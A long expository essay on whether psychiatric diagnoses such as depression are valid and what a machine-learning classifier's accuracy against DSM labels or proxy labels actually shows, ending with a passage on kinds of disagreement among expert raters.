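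Even within one diagnosis, patients can differ greatly. There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression, and 29 of them include neither of the two main symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. That leaves

256 − 29 = 227

combinations that qualify. Several of the nine symptoms also cover opposites, such as sleeping too much and sleeping too little. One patient may have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another may have loss of interest, too much sleep, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. They have the same diagnosis but no symptom in common.

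Counts that divide the criteria more finely are far higher. *Decision Models and Technology Can Help Psychiatry Develop Biomarkers* (Barron, Baker and colleagues, 2021) cites at least 488,425 ways to qualify for a depressive episode under DSM-IV and more than seven trillion for schizophrenia under DSM-5. These numbers are large partly because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of any list. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that varied symptoms can have one underlying disease. The tremor, stooped posture and shuffling walk of Parkinson's disease, for example, all result from the loss of cells in one region of the brain. But dropsy, an old diagnosis for swelling caused by fluid, turned out to have no single underlying disease.

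Together, these findings make it unlikely that each DSM diagnosis has its own cause and mechanism, though a particular category could still correspond to a real disease. Aftab adds that the categories are not arbitrary, since they have some value for predicting outcomes and guiding care.

### The comparison with hypertension

A common reply is that sound medical categories don't need sharp boundaries. Blood pressure, for example, varies continuously across the population, but doctors still diagnose hypertension because it raises the risk of heart disease and stroke, and treatment lowers that risk.

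Kendell and Jablensky accept the comparison with hypertension for the boundary between depression and normal health, which they say people have to draw on practical grounds. But hypertension seems to fail their own test of validity, which is a reason to doubt that a medical category needs a natural boundary to be sound. They could answer that hypertension is an extremely useful category, and that nobody needs to claim that it is also valid.

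But the comparison does not help with the boundaries between disorders. A patient's blood pressure can be near the threshold, but doctors don't confuse high blood pressure with asthma. In psychiatry, clinicians have to decide whether the same complaints amount to depression, an anxiety disorder or both.

Aftab points out that doctors set the threshold for hypertension to manage cardiovascular risk, whereas most DSM thresholds do not clearly optimise anything. He recalls Robert Spitzer's explanation for requiring five symptoms of depression: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." The DSM reportedly set a 12-month minimum for prolonged grief disorder, longer than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash.

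If depression is like hypertension, an AI has to estimate correctly how severe the patient's symptoms are. Whether they are severe enough to count as depression depends on a threshold that someone has chosen for a purpose, such as offering therapy to the people most likely to benefit. Two clinics with different purposes could give the same patient different labels without either being mistaken.

### Symptoms that cause one another

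Doctors usually assume that a disease causes its symptoms. Denny Borsboom, who also developed the causal account of validity, is the best-known advocate of a different idea, the network theory of mental disorders. On this theory, depression consists of symptoms that cause one another. A woman under stress at work may sleep badly. Poor sleep makes her tired, tiredness makes her fall behind, and guilt about falling behind keeps her awake. If the links are strong enough, the cycle can continue after the stress at work has ended.

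In Borsboom's network theory, the network consists of a patient's symptoms and other features of the disorder, and the effects they have on one another. The theory is unrelated to Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws, which was an account of how constructs get their meaning.

The theory can explain why disorders overlap without assuming a shared disease. Insomnia and poor concentration are symptoms of both depression and generalized anxiety disorder. Worry may cause these symptoms, which may then lead to low mood. The theory also explains why decades of searching have not found a single biological cause of depression.

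Evidence for the links is harder to get. Zautra explains that the lines in a typical statistical network represent associations between symptoms after controlling for the other symptoms in the network. Two symptoms can be associated because something outside the network, such as chronic pain, affects both. A better test would be to treat a patient's insomnia and see whether the other symptoms ease as predicted from the network. Zautra adds that the network approach does not yet provide its own classification.

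An AI diagnosis would then have to match how a patient's symptoms affect one another. "Depressed" would be right for the woman whose sleep, tiredness and guilt form a cycle, but not for someone with the same symptoms for unrelated reasons. A single interview provides little evidence about this, so developers would need repeated reports from the same people.

### Dimensions and biological systems

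The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) replaces the categories with scales. Its researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain why some symptoms tend to occur together. They arrange the dimensions in a hierarchy, with narrow groups of symptoms at the bottom and a general tendency to mental illness, called the p factor, at the top. Between them are broader dimensions such as "internalizing", which covers much of depression and anxiety.

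HiTOP treats the overlap between depression and anxiety as expected rather than as a problem. Critics doubt that its dimensions explain anything. Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue that the dimensions describe patterns in symptom data, not diseases, and neglect the course of an illness over time. They don't object to dimensions as such, since they believe manic-depressive illness is dimensional. HiTOP also relies on expert judgment more than its emphasis on data suggests. According to Zautra, experts decided to keep bodily symptoms separate from the internalizing dimension, and factor analysis did not settle the matter.

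Under HiTOP, an AI would have to place a patient correctly on several scales. A yes-or-no answer about major depressive disorder would leave out most of what matters, and a classifier could match every such label but still rank patients badly within each group.

The US National Institute of Mental Health launched a biological approach, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), in 2009. RDoC researchers study functions such as reward learning across the range from normal to abnormal, using measures that include genes, brain circuits, behaviour and self-reports. A function qualifies for the framework only if there is evidence that a brain circuit or other biological system helps to carry it out. Bruce Cuthbert, a leader of the project, writes in an article on its role in future classification that the institute did not begin RDoC as a pilot for a new diagnostic system.

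The approach has produced some promising groupings. Aftab describes a research consortium that used brain recordings, eye tracking and cognitive tests to sort people with psychosis into three "biotypes", which cut across the usual diagnoses. Patients with low values on one electrical measure of brain activity may respond better to the drug clozapine, though researchers have yet to confirm this. Another research group found that about a quarter of patients with depression had reduced activity in brain regions for cognitive control, and that these patients responded poorly to standard antidepressants.

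*Beyond DSM Categories* distinguishes between describing how symptoms group together, predicting what will happen to patients, and identifying a biological disease. Researchers can easily confuse these, but a grouping that predicts treatment response might still not be a disease.

Under RDoC, a correct AI judgment would have to match how a particular system is working in the patient, as assessed by laboratory tasks and biological measures. DSM labels could not be used to check the judgment, because people with the same diagnosis may differ in how that system works.

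### People who respond to their labels

The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a different difficulty in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995). He argued that people, unlike quarks, can change when others classify them, because they know about the classification and react to it. Telling a person that they have a disorder, for example, may change how they understand their past, what they notice about themselves and how others treat them. These changes may then lead experts to revise the category.

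Hacking's main example was multiple personality. Psychiatrists in the early 1970s thought it extremely rare. As books, films and specialist clinics made it familiar, diagnoses in North America rose into the thousands, and patients began to report more personalities than earlier patients had. Better recognition could explain part of the rise. Hacking thought patients had also learned this way of being ill, usually without pretending, from their culture and their therapists.

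In *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?* (2026), Veldmeijer and van Os argue that thinking in DSM categories can act as an "identity intervention". Veldmeijer writes from experience as a patient and van Os as a psychiatrist. Their testimony illustrates how a diagnosis can change the way people see themselves, but it cannot show how often or by how much.

A condition can be real and still be subject to looping. Hacking accepted that autism, for example, could have a biological basis that is unaffected by what anyone calls it, even though autistic people respond to the idea of autism. His argument about looping applies most strongly to symptoms that depend on how people interpret themselves.

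If Hacking is right, an AI diagnosis has to match the patient as they are now, including any changes that earlier diagnoses helped to cause. Labels from another decade or culture may describe people who were ill in a different way. If an AI system tells many people that they have a disorder, some of its later accuracy may come from those people changing to fit the description.

### Why the results do not add up to one verdict

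Zautra argues that researchers cannot yet test the DSM, HiTOP, the network theory and RDoC against one another to choose the most valid, because validity means something different in each. He calls this the problem of disparate validation.

The DSM's supporters mainly ask whether a diagnosis predicts course and treatment response. HiTOP's researchers ask first whether a dimension accounts for how symptoms vary together. Network theorists want a testable hypothesis about how symptoms interact, and RDoC's researchers want a link to a biological system.

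Suppose a team tests a set of depression diagnoses and finds that they predict relapse fairly well. The symptoms behind them mostly belong to a dimension that also covers anxiety, the data do not show which symptoms cause which, and no biological measure matches the diagnoses. A supporter of the DSM could count the relapse result as a success and leave the missing biomarker for later research. An RDoC researcher would consider the missing biomarker the main failure. A HiTOP researcher would object that the diagnoses split up a broader dimension, and a network theorist would say that nobody has tested what matters, which is how the symptoms cause one another. Averaging the four results would not measure how valid the diagnoses are.

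Evidence can also conflict within a single framework. For schizophrenia, evidence from the course of illness can favour the narrow definition while evidence from families favours the broad one. Aftab notes that there is no standard, defensible method for weighing conflicting validators.

Zautra recommends that each group clarify its own standards and criticise the others without expecting to merge with them. In the meantime, he would compare the systems by their usefulness in the clinic. He also finds that HiTOP and RDoC eventually return to some of Robins and Guze's evidence, such as prognosis and response to treatment, which makes this comparison more feasible. Researchers could test which system best predicts whether a patient will recover on a given drug. Doing best on that test would justify using a system in the clinic, but its account of what depression is might still be wrong.

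Zautra's argument means that an AI developer who calls labels "validated" without naming the standard has described them incompletely. A classifier might match labels that are valid by the DSM's standard but fail against HiTOP's scales for the same patients, and neither result would show that the other was a mistake.

### When the criteria change

DSM-5 replaced DSM-IV in 2013. One of its changes, as *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning* describes, was to combine alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence into one alcohol use disorder with mild, moderate and severe forms. Under DSM-IV, one problem from a list of four was enough for a diagnosis of abuse, while dependence required three from a separate list of seven. DSM-5 has one list of 11 and requires at least two. The change affected people in both directions:

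| The person's only drinking problems | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Often drives after drinking | Alcohol abuse | No diagnosis |
| Often drinks more than intended and has failed to cut down | No diagnosis | Mild alcohol use disorder |

Suppose a classifier from 2012 labelled both people correctly under DSM-IV. In 2014 a developer tests it on the same two records with DSM-5 labels, and both answers are marked wrong. Neither the people nor the classifier has changed. The driver still meets the DSM-IV criteria for alcohol abuse but does not have a DSM-5 alcohol use disorder. The classifier became wrong only if its users now treat its output as a judgment under DSM-5.

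When a manual's criteria define the label, anyone who calls a diagnosis correct has to specify the edition. If the label instead refers to an underlying disease, as a realist would hold, no edition is needed, because revising the criteria doesn't change who has the disease. But the criteria are then only evidence about the disease, so matching them perfectly would not prove the diagnosis correct.

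A newer edition of the DSM is not necessarily better evidence than an older one. DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion, but the follow-up studies Maj cites suggest the older rule may have been closer to the truth for some grieving patients. A realist who accepts that evidence could think an old classifier was right not to call a recent widow depressed and that the new labels are wrong.

The two editions may serve different practical purposes. DSM-5 makes it easier to offer treatment to a grieving person who needs it, while the older rule reduces the risk of treating ordinary grief as an illness. Hacking's argument implies that changing the criteria may eventually change the patients too, if mourners start to think of their grief as a disorder.

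### The manual's next form

In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the DSM's future. Its strategic committee, which had been preparing the papers since 2024, proposed keeping diagnoses as one of four parts of a new structure and suggested renaming the manual the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. WBHM (2026) reported that month that the association had not settled on a name or a strict timetable, but by May Psychiatric News was reporting that the manual would take the new name.

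Aftab reports that the committee accepts that DSM diagnoses are not natural kinds, meaning divisions that exist in nature whether or not anyone draws them. It argues that clinicians still need categories because they have to choose among a limited number of treatments. It also wants to give up the DSM's neutrality about causes and acknowledge that biology and environment interact to produce mental disorders.

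Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that adding biomarkers and social factors to diagnoses will not help if the diagnoses are false. Ruffalo would rank diagnoses by how well the evidence supports them, and Ghaemi would replace the manual with research criteria built on validators. Aftab, who is more sympathetic to the committee, also wants the manual to show how much evidence supports each diagnosis. He complains that a reader of the current manual would think all diagnoses had the same standing.

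One proposal would let clinicians choose how specific to be. A doctor with little information could diagnose "psychosis" and leave open whether the patient has schizophrenia. The broader label might be correct when a more specific one would be a guess. Developers would then have to decide whether a classifier's output of "schizophrenia" matches a doctor's label of "psychosis".

The committee also wants to make the manual an online "living document", updated regularly instead of reissued every decade or two. People are already requesting changes. Mirhom (2026), in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, argues for a separate diagnosis of postpartum psychosis. Clinicians now record a mood disorder or a brief psychotic disorder and add that it began during pregnancy or within four weeks after delivery. If the association adopted the new diagnosis while a team was labelling records,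 two clinicians could give the same woman different labels a month apart and both be following the manual. The team would have to record the date of the criteria with each label.

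## What accuracy against a diagnostic label shows

Psychiatrists disagree about what their diagnoses name, but developers still train and score classifiers on those diagnoses. High accuracy against such labels is misleading, van Oosterzee argues in *AI and mental health* (2024), if people take it to show that the diagnoses are valid. Her argument runs as follows:

- A supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples, learns to reproduce the labels.
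- In psychiatry the labels are usually DSM diagnoses, whose validity is doubtful.
- A classifier that reproduces them is therefore no more valid than the clinicians' own judgments.
- Its accuracy measures only how closely it copies the clinicians, so high accuracy cannot validate the categories, and building such classifiers may entrench them.

Van Oosterzee calls these classifiers "expert mimicry" systems. One of her examples is a study in which a classifier distinguished depressed patients from healthy people by their brain scans with 79% to 83% accuracy. In her view, this shows that the classifier usually gave the psychiatrists' answer, not that their category corresponds to a disease.

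### Whether a classifier can improve on its labels

A classifier can end up more accurate than the labels it was trained on if the errors in those labels are random. Training rewards it for matching the labels, but it can still learn the rule behind them, as in the simulations by Richie and colleagues.

Van Oosterzee is right about errors that clinicians share, since the classifier will learn those too. She is also right about faults in the diagnostic category. If the DSM puts two diseases under one name, a classifier that only predicts whether that name applies cannot separate them.

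The evidence on psychiatric categories supports her doubts about their validity, though many diagnoses have some value for predicting outcomes. She calls their reliability generally acceptable, but it was low for depression in the DSM-5 field trials. Low reliability partly undermines her argument, because the more random error the labels contain, the more room a classifier has to improve on them.

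She also argues that faster diagnosis would do little for patients, since the existing tools are already cheap. But clinicians do not always use them. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) cites a study of over 2,000 primary care patients in which doctors diagnosed depression in only 37.7% of those who scored high on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. A classifier that flagged the undiagnosed high scorers for a longer interview could help some of them, even if depression is not a single disease.

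Van Oosterzee sets too strict a standard when she claims that nobody could tell whether a classifier had discovered a real disease process. She says researchers would need a second set of labels based on the underlying mechanism, which they don't have because the mechanism is unknown. But if a classifier's answers predicted relapse and response to treatment better than clinicians' diagnoses did, that would be evidence that it had found something the clinicians missed, even if nobody yet knew the mechanism. Van Oosterzee herself mentions a three-month follow-up as a way to check clinicians' diagnoses.

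She warns that AI tools built on DSM categories would make those categories harder to change, when insurers, researchers and developers of treatments already organise their work around them. That is plausible, but she offers no direct evidence that it has happened. *Machine learning and its impact on psychiatric nosology* (Starke, Elger and De Clercq, 2023) reports interviews with 15 Swiss and German experts. All of them wanted a better classification, but most doubted that machine learning would provide one. "That's where the dragon bites its own tail," said one, because researchers train the algorithms on categories they have assigned in advance. The same expert thought the algorithms might still suggest hypotheses and lead psychiatrists to reconsider some labels.

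### Inputs that already contain the diagnosis

How much a high score shows also depends on the information the classifier receives. *Neural Language Models with Distant Supervision to Identify Major Depressive Disorder* (2021) describes a model that reads clinical notes and sorts them by whether the patient has major depression, possibly has it or does not have it. For the definite cases it reached an F1 of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases that it finds. The score is good for a program that searches medical records, but clinicians write their conclusions in their notes, so the model may only have learned to find a diagnosis that someone had already made.

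Questionnaires can create a less obvious circularity. *Detecting depression using an ensemble classifier based on Quality of Life scales* counts people as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and its classifier predicts this from scales that ask about their quality of life. Someone who reports exhaustion on one form will probably report it on the other, so part of any success the classifier has comes from asking the same person similar questions twice.

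Recorded interviews raise the same problem. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) examined classifiers for E-DAIC, a widely used set of 275 interviews in English with labels based on the PHQ-8 questionnaire. They used a language model to rate short stretches of each interview by how much the person talked about symptoms of depression, then compared the classifiers' scores for symptom-heavy and symptom-light stretches from the same person. Text classifiers gave much higher depression scores to the symptom-heavy stretches, while audio classifiers' scores hardly changed. The text classifiers seem to depend heavily on people describing their symptoms, which people also do when they answer the questionnaire.

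Ishikawa and Duke also warn that a classifier can learn from the interviewer's side of the conversation. If interviewers ask more about past treatment when a person mentions a history of mental illness, the classifier can learn to base its predictions on those questions rather than the answers.

A circular classifier can still be useful. A clinic with thousands of recorded interviews and no questionnaires might use one to decide whom to call back. But the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the category is valid. For example, if researchers invented a "Monday syndrome", defined as headaches plus a dislike of Mondays, a classifier could detect it almost perfectly from interviews about headaches and Mondays.

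### What brain scans have shown

Clinicians don't use brain scans to diagnose depression, so scans are a more independent input. If a classifier could identify from scans alone which people had the diagnosis, those people would have to share something besides what they had told a clinician. The scans would have to contain some trace of what the clinician was judging, or of something that tends to accompany it. Such a result would be convergent evidence for the category, and Van Oosterzee gives this possibility too little weight.

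The pattern a classifier relies on might be misleading. *Machine learning for psychiatry* (Hedderich and Eickhoff, 2020) points out that a depression classifier might detect the effects of childhood trauma if many of the patients had a history of it. It would then miss depressed people without such a history. Years of medication could mislead a classifier in a similar way.

Early studies reported high accuracy. *Can we diagnose mental disorders in children?* cites three reviews in which the median accuracy for classifying depression was 79%, 82% and 86.7%. Larger studies have found much lower accuracy. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, describe a competition in which 49 teams used scans from 2,240 participants to classify people as depressed or healthy, with accuracy between 60% and 65%.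 Flint and colleagues then took equal numbers of patients and healthy people from the same data, 1,868 in all, and reached 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Winter, Blanke and Leenings, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, trained more than 2.4 million models on data from 1,801 people, and none exceeded 62%. The two projects share some researchers and may share some participants, so they are not fully independent.

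Flint and colleagues also showed how smaller studies could have reached such high figures. They tested one trained classifier on many random samples of 20 people, and its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. It reached 70% or more in 30% of those samples, compared with 13% of samples of 100 people. If journals prefer to publish high scores, many published results will be high by chance.

Errors in the diagnoses do not explain the low accuracy in the large studies. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, a classifier that matched 61% of them would have a true accuracy of about 68%, by the formula for scores from imperfect human checkers. It would still misjudge almost a third of the people.

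These results count against the idea that everyone diagnosed with depression shares a brain difference that current scans can detect. They count less against other views, such as Borsboom's network theory, which gives little reason to expect a single pattern in the brain.

The category could also contain a real disease along with other problems. Suppose 25% of the patients and 3% of the healthy comparison group have a particular brain disease. A classifier that detected this disease perfectly would match 25% of the patients' labels and 97% of the healthy people's. In a sample with equal numbers of both, its accuracy would be 61%, the same as the real figure. Nobody has shown that the real figure arose this way, but the example supports van Oosterzee's point that a classifier could find a real disease and still score badly against DSM labels.

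Genetic data have given somewhat better results when combined with other records. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) cites a study that used Danish national registers and genetic data to predict five diagnoses, including depression. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random person with the diagnosis than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance level. But registers are less independent of clinicians' judgments than scans are, because people's earlier contacts with health services may already reflect those judgments.

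### Learning from the cases a classifier gets wrong

If the labels are doubtful, a classifier's disagreement with them may be informative. Hedderich and Eickhoff argue that perfect accuracy against clinical labels may not be desirable, and that clinicians should examine the people a classifier gets "wrong". When a classifier labels a healthy volunteer depressed, the cause may be a technical fault, but the volunteer may also have mild symptoms or share part of their life history with the patients.

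Such an examination needs a comparison group. Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 500 healthy volunteers depressed, and clinicians find mild symptoms in 10 of the 50. That means little if a fifth of the other volunteers have mild symptoms too. If only 18 of the other 450 do, the rates are 20% and 4%, and the classifier has probably detected something real. The clinicians should not know which volunteers the classifier labeled depressed, since they could find something unusual in almost anyone's history if they expected to.

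The patients whom the classifier labels healthy deserve the same attention, because they may have recovered by the time of the scan or have a form of depression that the classifier cannot detect. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a classifier error, because otherwise they could explain away every mistake as a discovery.

### Why published accuracy looks better than clinical agreement

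Morgado also describes a meta-analysis of 176 studies, with 60,926 participants, that classified major depression by biological and neuropsychological markers. The pooled accuracy was 82.5%. With equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, this corresponds to a kappa of

(0.825 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.65

Pairs of clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials reached an agreement score of 0.28. A classifier given a brain scan or test results appears to agree with a clinician far better than a second clinician does after talking to the patient.

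The two figures come from very different conditions. Clinicians in the field trials interviewed patients as they normally would, whereas research teams often use structured interviews. Trained raters used a structured interview for every diagnosis in the data that Flint and colleagues used. Structured interviews can produce more consistent labels, as they did in the study by Hoyer and colleagues, and consistent labels are easier for a classifier to match.

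Research samples also leave out many difficult cases. The data used by Flint and colleagues excluded anyone with a substance-related disorder or a severe medical condition, and the healthy participants had never had a psychiatric disorder. A classifier tested on such a sample does not have to distinguish depression from PTSD or alcohol problems, which made diagnosis hard in the field trials. Hedderich and Eickhoff note that doctors rarely face a choice between one disease and none.

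Case selection can have a large effect on measured accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right in 90% of clear cases and 55% of doubtful ones. It scores 90% in a study that recruits only clear cases, but 72.5% in a clinic where half the patients are doubtful cases.

But structured interviews and selected patients cannot fully explain the gap, because Flint and colleagues had both advantages and reached only 61%. Much of the rest probably comes from how researchers tested their classifiers. Most used internal validation, which tests a classifier on people from the same dataset it learned from, so high accuracy may reflect peculiarities of one clinic or scanner. Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, list further problems in earlier work, including small samples and data leakage, where information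 about the test cases reaches the classifier during training. Morgado reports that a review of psychiatric classifiers based on brain images rated 83.1% of them at high risk of bias.

Ishikawa and Duke reproduced two published systems, for Chinese and Italian interviews, that scored about 0.95 on their own datasets. Both did substantially worse on interviews from other datasets. Model rankings can be unstable even within one dataset. They tried 96 model configurations on E-DAIC, whose official test set has 56 people. The configuration that did best in cross-validation, where each part of the development data serves once as the test set, came 20th on the official test.

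Some of the difference between 82.5% and 61% may be real, because the meta-analysis also covers markers other than brain scans, which may be more informative. A fair comparison with clinicians would use unselected patients. One clinician would diagnose each patient, and researchers would compare how often a second clinician and the classifier each matched that diagnosis. The pooled figure of 82.5% does not show that the classifier would match it more often than the second clinician.

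### One set of records, three definitions of depression

Tonge and Adams tested how much the choice of label matters by keeping the patients and the inputs the same. They used electronic records from 644,387 adults who visited community health centres and similar clinics in the United States between 2012 and 2019. The inputs included age, race, marital status, blood pressure, chronic illnesses and social circumstances. They trained one decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of simple questions, on each of three labels:

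- Provider-coded: a clinician had entered a code for a depressive disorder.
- Patient-reported: the patient scored 26 or 27 out of 27 on the PHQ-9.
- Concordant: both of these were true.

The patients and their clinicians often disagreed. About 43% of patients scored at or above the usual cutoff of 10, but only 19% had a depression code. Even among those who scored 26 or 27, only 44.5% had one. *Using large biobanks for psychiatric genomic research* found similarly low agreement between self-reported depression and diagnostic codes in another large American dataset (kappa = 0.30).

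Tonge and Adams trained each tree on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest. Sensitivity is the share of people with the label whom the tree found, specificity is the share of the others it correctly cleared, and precision is the share of its positive answers that matched the label:

| Label | Patients with the label | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
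| Provider-coded | 18.9% | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Patient-reported | 1.3% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Concordant | about 0.6% | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

All three trees perform poorly, and their AUC values, which do not depend on how common a label is, are almost identical. The provider-coded tree has far higher precision than the others mostly because its label is much more common.

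The two labels also differed in how severe the depression had to be, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who supplied the label. The provider codes covered every kind of depressive disorder, while the patient-reported label required a nearly maximal score. When Tonge and Adams lowered the patient-reported cutoff to 20, sensitivity rose from 0.28 to 0.49, a much larger change than the difference between the provider-coded tree and the original patient-reported one.

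Changing the label affected the trees' most important features more clearly than their accuracy. Tonge and Adams ranked the features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. For the provider-coded label, the top five were an anxiety diagnosis, being White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For the patient-reported label, they were being younger, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and two measures of blood pressure. The concordant tree relied on being younger, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried, not having hypertension and being heterosexual.

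Race was among the top features only for the provider-coded label. One explanation is that clinicians record depression more readily in White patients, and the tree learned that pattern. Tonge and Adams cite a supporting experiment in which doctors were less certain of their diagnosis when a simulated patient with probable depression was Black than when an otherwise identical patient was White. The rankings are only weak evidence, though, because a single decision tree can change a lot with small changes in the data. Some inputs also had many missing values, such as sexual orientation, which was not recorded for about half the patients.

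The anxiety diagnosis is also a code that a clinician entered, so it is not independent of the provider-coded label. Whether a clinician asks about mental health may affect whether they record either condition. An anxiety diagnosis mostly pushed predictions towards depression in the provider-coded and concordant trees, but in the patient-reported tree it pushed predictions for several patients away from depression. This is what one would expect if the anxiety code partly reflects how clinicians keep records.

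Tonge and Adams conclude that models should include the patient's own report. That would catch people whom clinicians overlook, but physical illness can also raise a questionnaire score, so a high score doesn't always mean the clinician missed depression. The study provides stronger evidence that "a model for predicting depression" can mean several things, even with the same patients and inputs.

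### Labels from forums and profiles

Many datasets are labeled with proxies instead of a clinician's diagnosis or a questionnaire score. A proxy is a fact that is easier to collect and that researchers hope will stand in for the diagnosis. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) describes two common proxies from social media: belonging to a forum about depression, and posting a statement such as "I have depression".

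Both proxies let researchers label thousands of people without meeting them, but they partly measure something else. A depression forum can include relatives, people who have recovered and people who only suspect they are depressed, and most depressed people may never post there. A classifier trained on forum membership could score highly by recognising people who discuss depression in public, and still miss someone who has stopped talking to anyone. Shani and Stade report that such proxies have poor validity when researchers check them against outside evidence.

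A true statement can also go out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) examines how long a self-disclosed diagnosis of depression remains a valid label, and notes that it is usually treated as permanent, which conflicts with what clinicians know. Suppose a woman posts in 2020 that her doctor has diagnosed her with depression, and she recovers the next year. A dataset that labels her whole account "depressed" would train a classifier to treat her cheerful posts from 2023 as signs of depression.

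Shani and Stade recommend checking a proxy against clinical data for at least some participants, or combining several proxies. If 200 forum members agreed to a diagnostic interview, for example, researchers could estimate how many of the forum labels were right. They would also need to interview people outside the forum, since some of them would be depressed too. Shani and Stade accept that full interviews are often too expensive and ask researchers to improve their measures by at least one step. At a minimum, researchers should say that they have predicted a self-description, not a diagnosis.

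### Choosing an outcome to predict

Van Oosterzee proposes to stop predicting diagnoses and instead predict things that would be useful for patients' care, such as their prognosis or which treatment they will respond to. Hedderich and Eickhoff also think treatment response may be the more relevant target. Doctors now choose treatments for depression largely by trial and error. According to *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response*, they need at least four weeks to find out that a drug has not worked, and the effects of psychotherapy can take 16 weeks to appear. A good prediction could spare a patient months of ineffective treatment.

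For example, *Using Machine Learning to Predict Remission in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* (Benoit, Dursun and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on clinical data from before treatment to predict whether a patient's depression would go into remission on the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Such a model can be useful even if nobody knows what depression is. Its developers can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the patient's depression goes into remission, without asking a panel of experts to vote.

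Changing the target to remission does not entirely remove the old problems. Researchers usually define remission as a low score on a symptom scale, so they still have to decide which symptoms count and where to set the cutoff. The diagnosis also still determines who enters the study.

Predicting remission is also different from predicting benefit. Suppose one patient has a 70% chance of remission with or without a drug, while another has a 40% chance with the drug and 15% without it. A model that correctly predicts remission on the drug will rank the first patient higher, although only the second benefits from it. To predict benefit, developers need data from trials that randomly assign patients to different treatments.

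Someone also has to decide which outcome matters. A developer might choose remission after eight weeks because trials record it, while a patient might care more about staying well for a year or returning to work. Van Oosterzee worries that tools for choosing antidepressants could draw attention away from psychological and social causes of suffering. A model trained only to choose between drugs can't recommend therapy or a change of job. Outcomes taken from medical records can introduce a different bias. A model that predicts hospital admission may rate people with little access to hospitals as low risk, however ill they are.

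Even two well-measured outcomes can conflict. Suppose drug X brings remission to 50% of patients and causes serious weight gain in 30%, while drug Y brings remission to 42% and causes serious weight gain in 5%. If these rates hold for every kind of patient, a model trained to maximise remission will always recommend X. Some patients would reasonably prefer Y, so the model could give them the wrong advice even if it predicted remission perfectly.

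## Error, ambiguity and principled disagreement among experts

Doctors can wait to see whether an antidepressant lifts a patient's depression. A chatbot's reply to someone who hints at suicide seldom has an outcome that anyone can check, so developers ask clinicians to rate the reply. The clinicians often disagree, and what would help depends on why they disagree.

### Three kinds of disagreement

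- Error: a rater misapplies the rater's own standard to the available facts.
- Ambiguity: the item lacks a fact that matters, or the instructions leave open how to treat the case, and raters fill the gap in different ways.
- Principled disagreement: raters have the same facts, understand one another's standards and apply their own without mistakes, but still give different labels because they disagree about what the standard should be.

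Missing information and vague boundaries count as ambiguity here. Rival definitions count as principled disagreement only if the raters would keep their definitions after hearing the alternatives. If a rater guessed what the instructions meant and would readily adopt another reading, the disagreement comes from ambiguity.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he no longer sees the point of anything, and two clinicians disagree about whether its reply was safe. If one overlooked a crisis number in the last line, that clinician will probably change the rating after a more careful reading. They may instead be picturing different men, one alone at night and the other seeing a therapist every week. Telling them which he is, or instructing them to assume the worst, should bring their ratings together. But if one believes that a chatbot must always direct such a person to a human, and the other believes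 that this drives people away, they will still disagree after rereading the reply carefully with all the facts.

Repeating the task mainly reveals slips, because a rater who misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake again. Showing raters the passage or definition they seem to have missed helps identify these misunderstandings, since someone who made an error will usually withdraw the label. A clearer rubric can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. For example, a clinician who must mark every reply without a crisis number as unsafe can do so and still think the rule is foolish. Researchers therefore need to ask raters both what label a rule requires and whether they endorse the rule.

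Some disagreements are only apparent. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed directly on 326 of 500 items. Adjudicators sorted the disputed cases they reviewed by cause. In 39% of these cases the answers were interchangeable, and in another 36% the difference had no clinical importance. Only 8% were clinically significant disagreements, and 7% came from ambiguous questions or evidence.

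### Adding context and adding rules

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured ambiguity separately from disagreement by asking each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of one score. A wide range means that the rater finds the item ambiguous. Raters disagree if their ranges overlap less than randomly placed ranges of the same width would:

disagreement = expected overlap − observed overlap

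Suppose two raters using a scale from 0 to 1 both accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8. They are unsure but not in conflict. Their ranges overlap completely, which counts as 1, while chance would give an overlap of 0.6, so disagreement is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If one rater accepts 0.1 to 0.4 and the other 0.6 to 0.9, each is fairly sure, but their ranges don't overlap. Chance would give an overlap of 0.3, so disagreement is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

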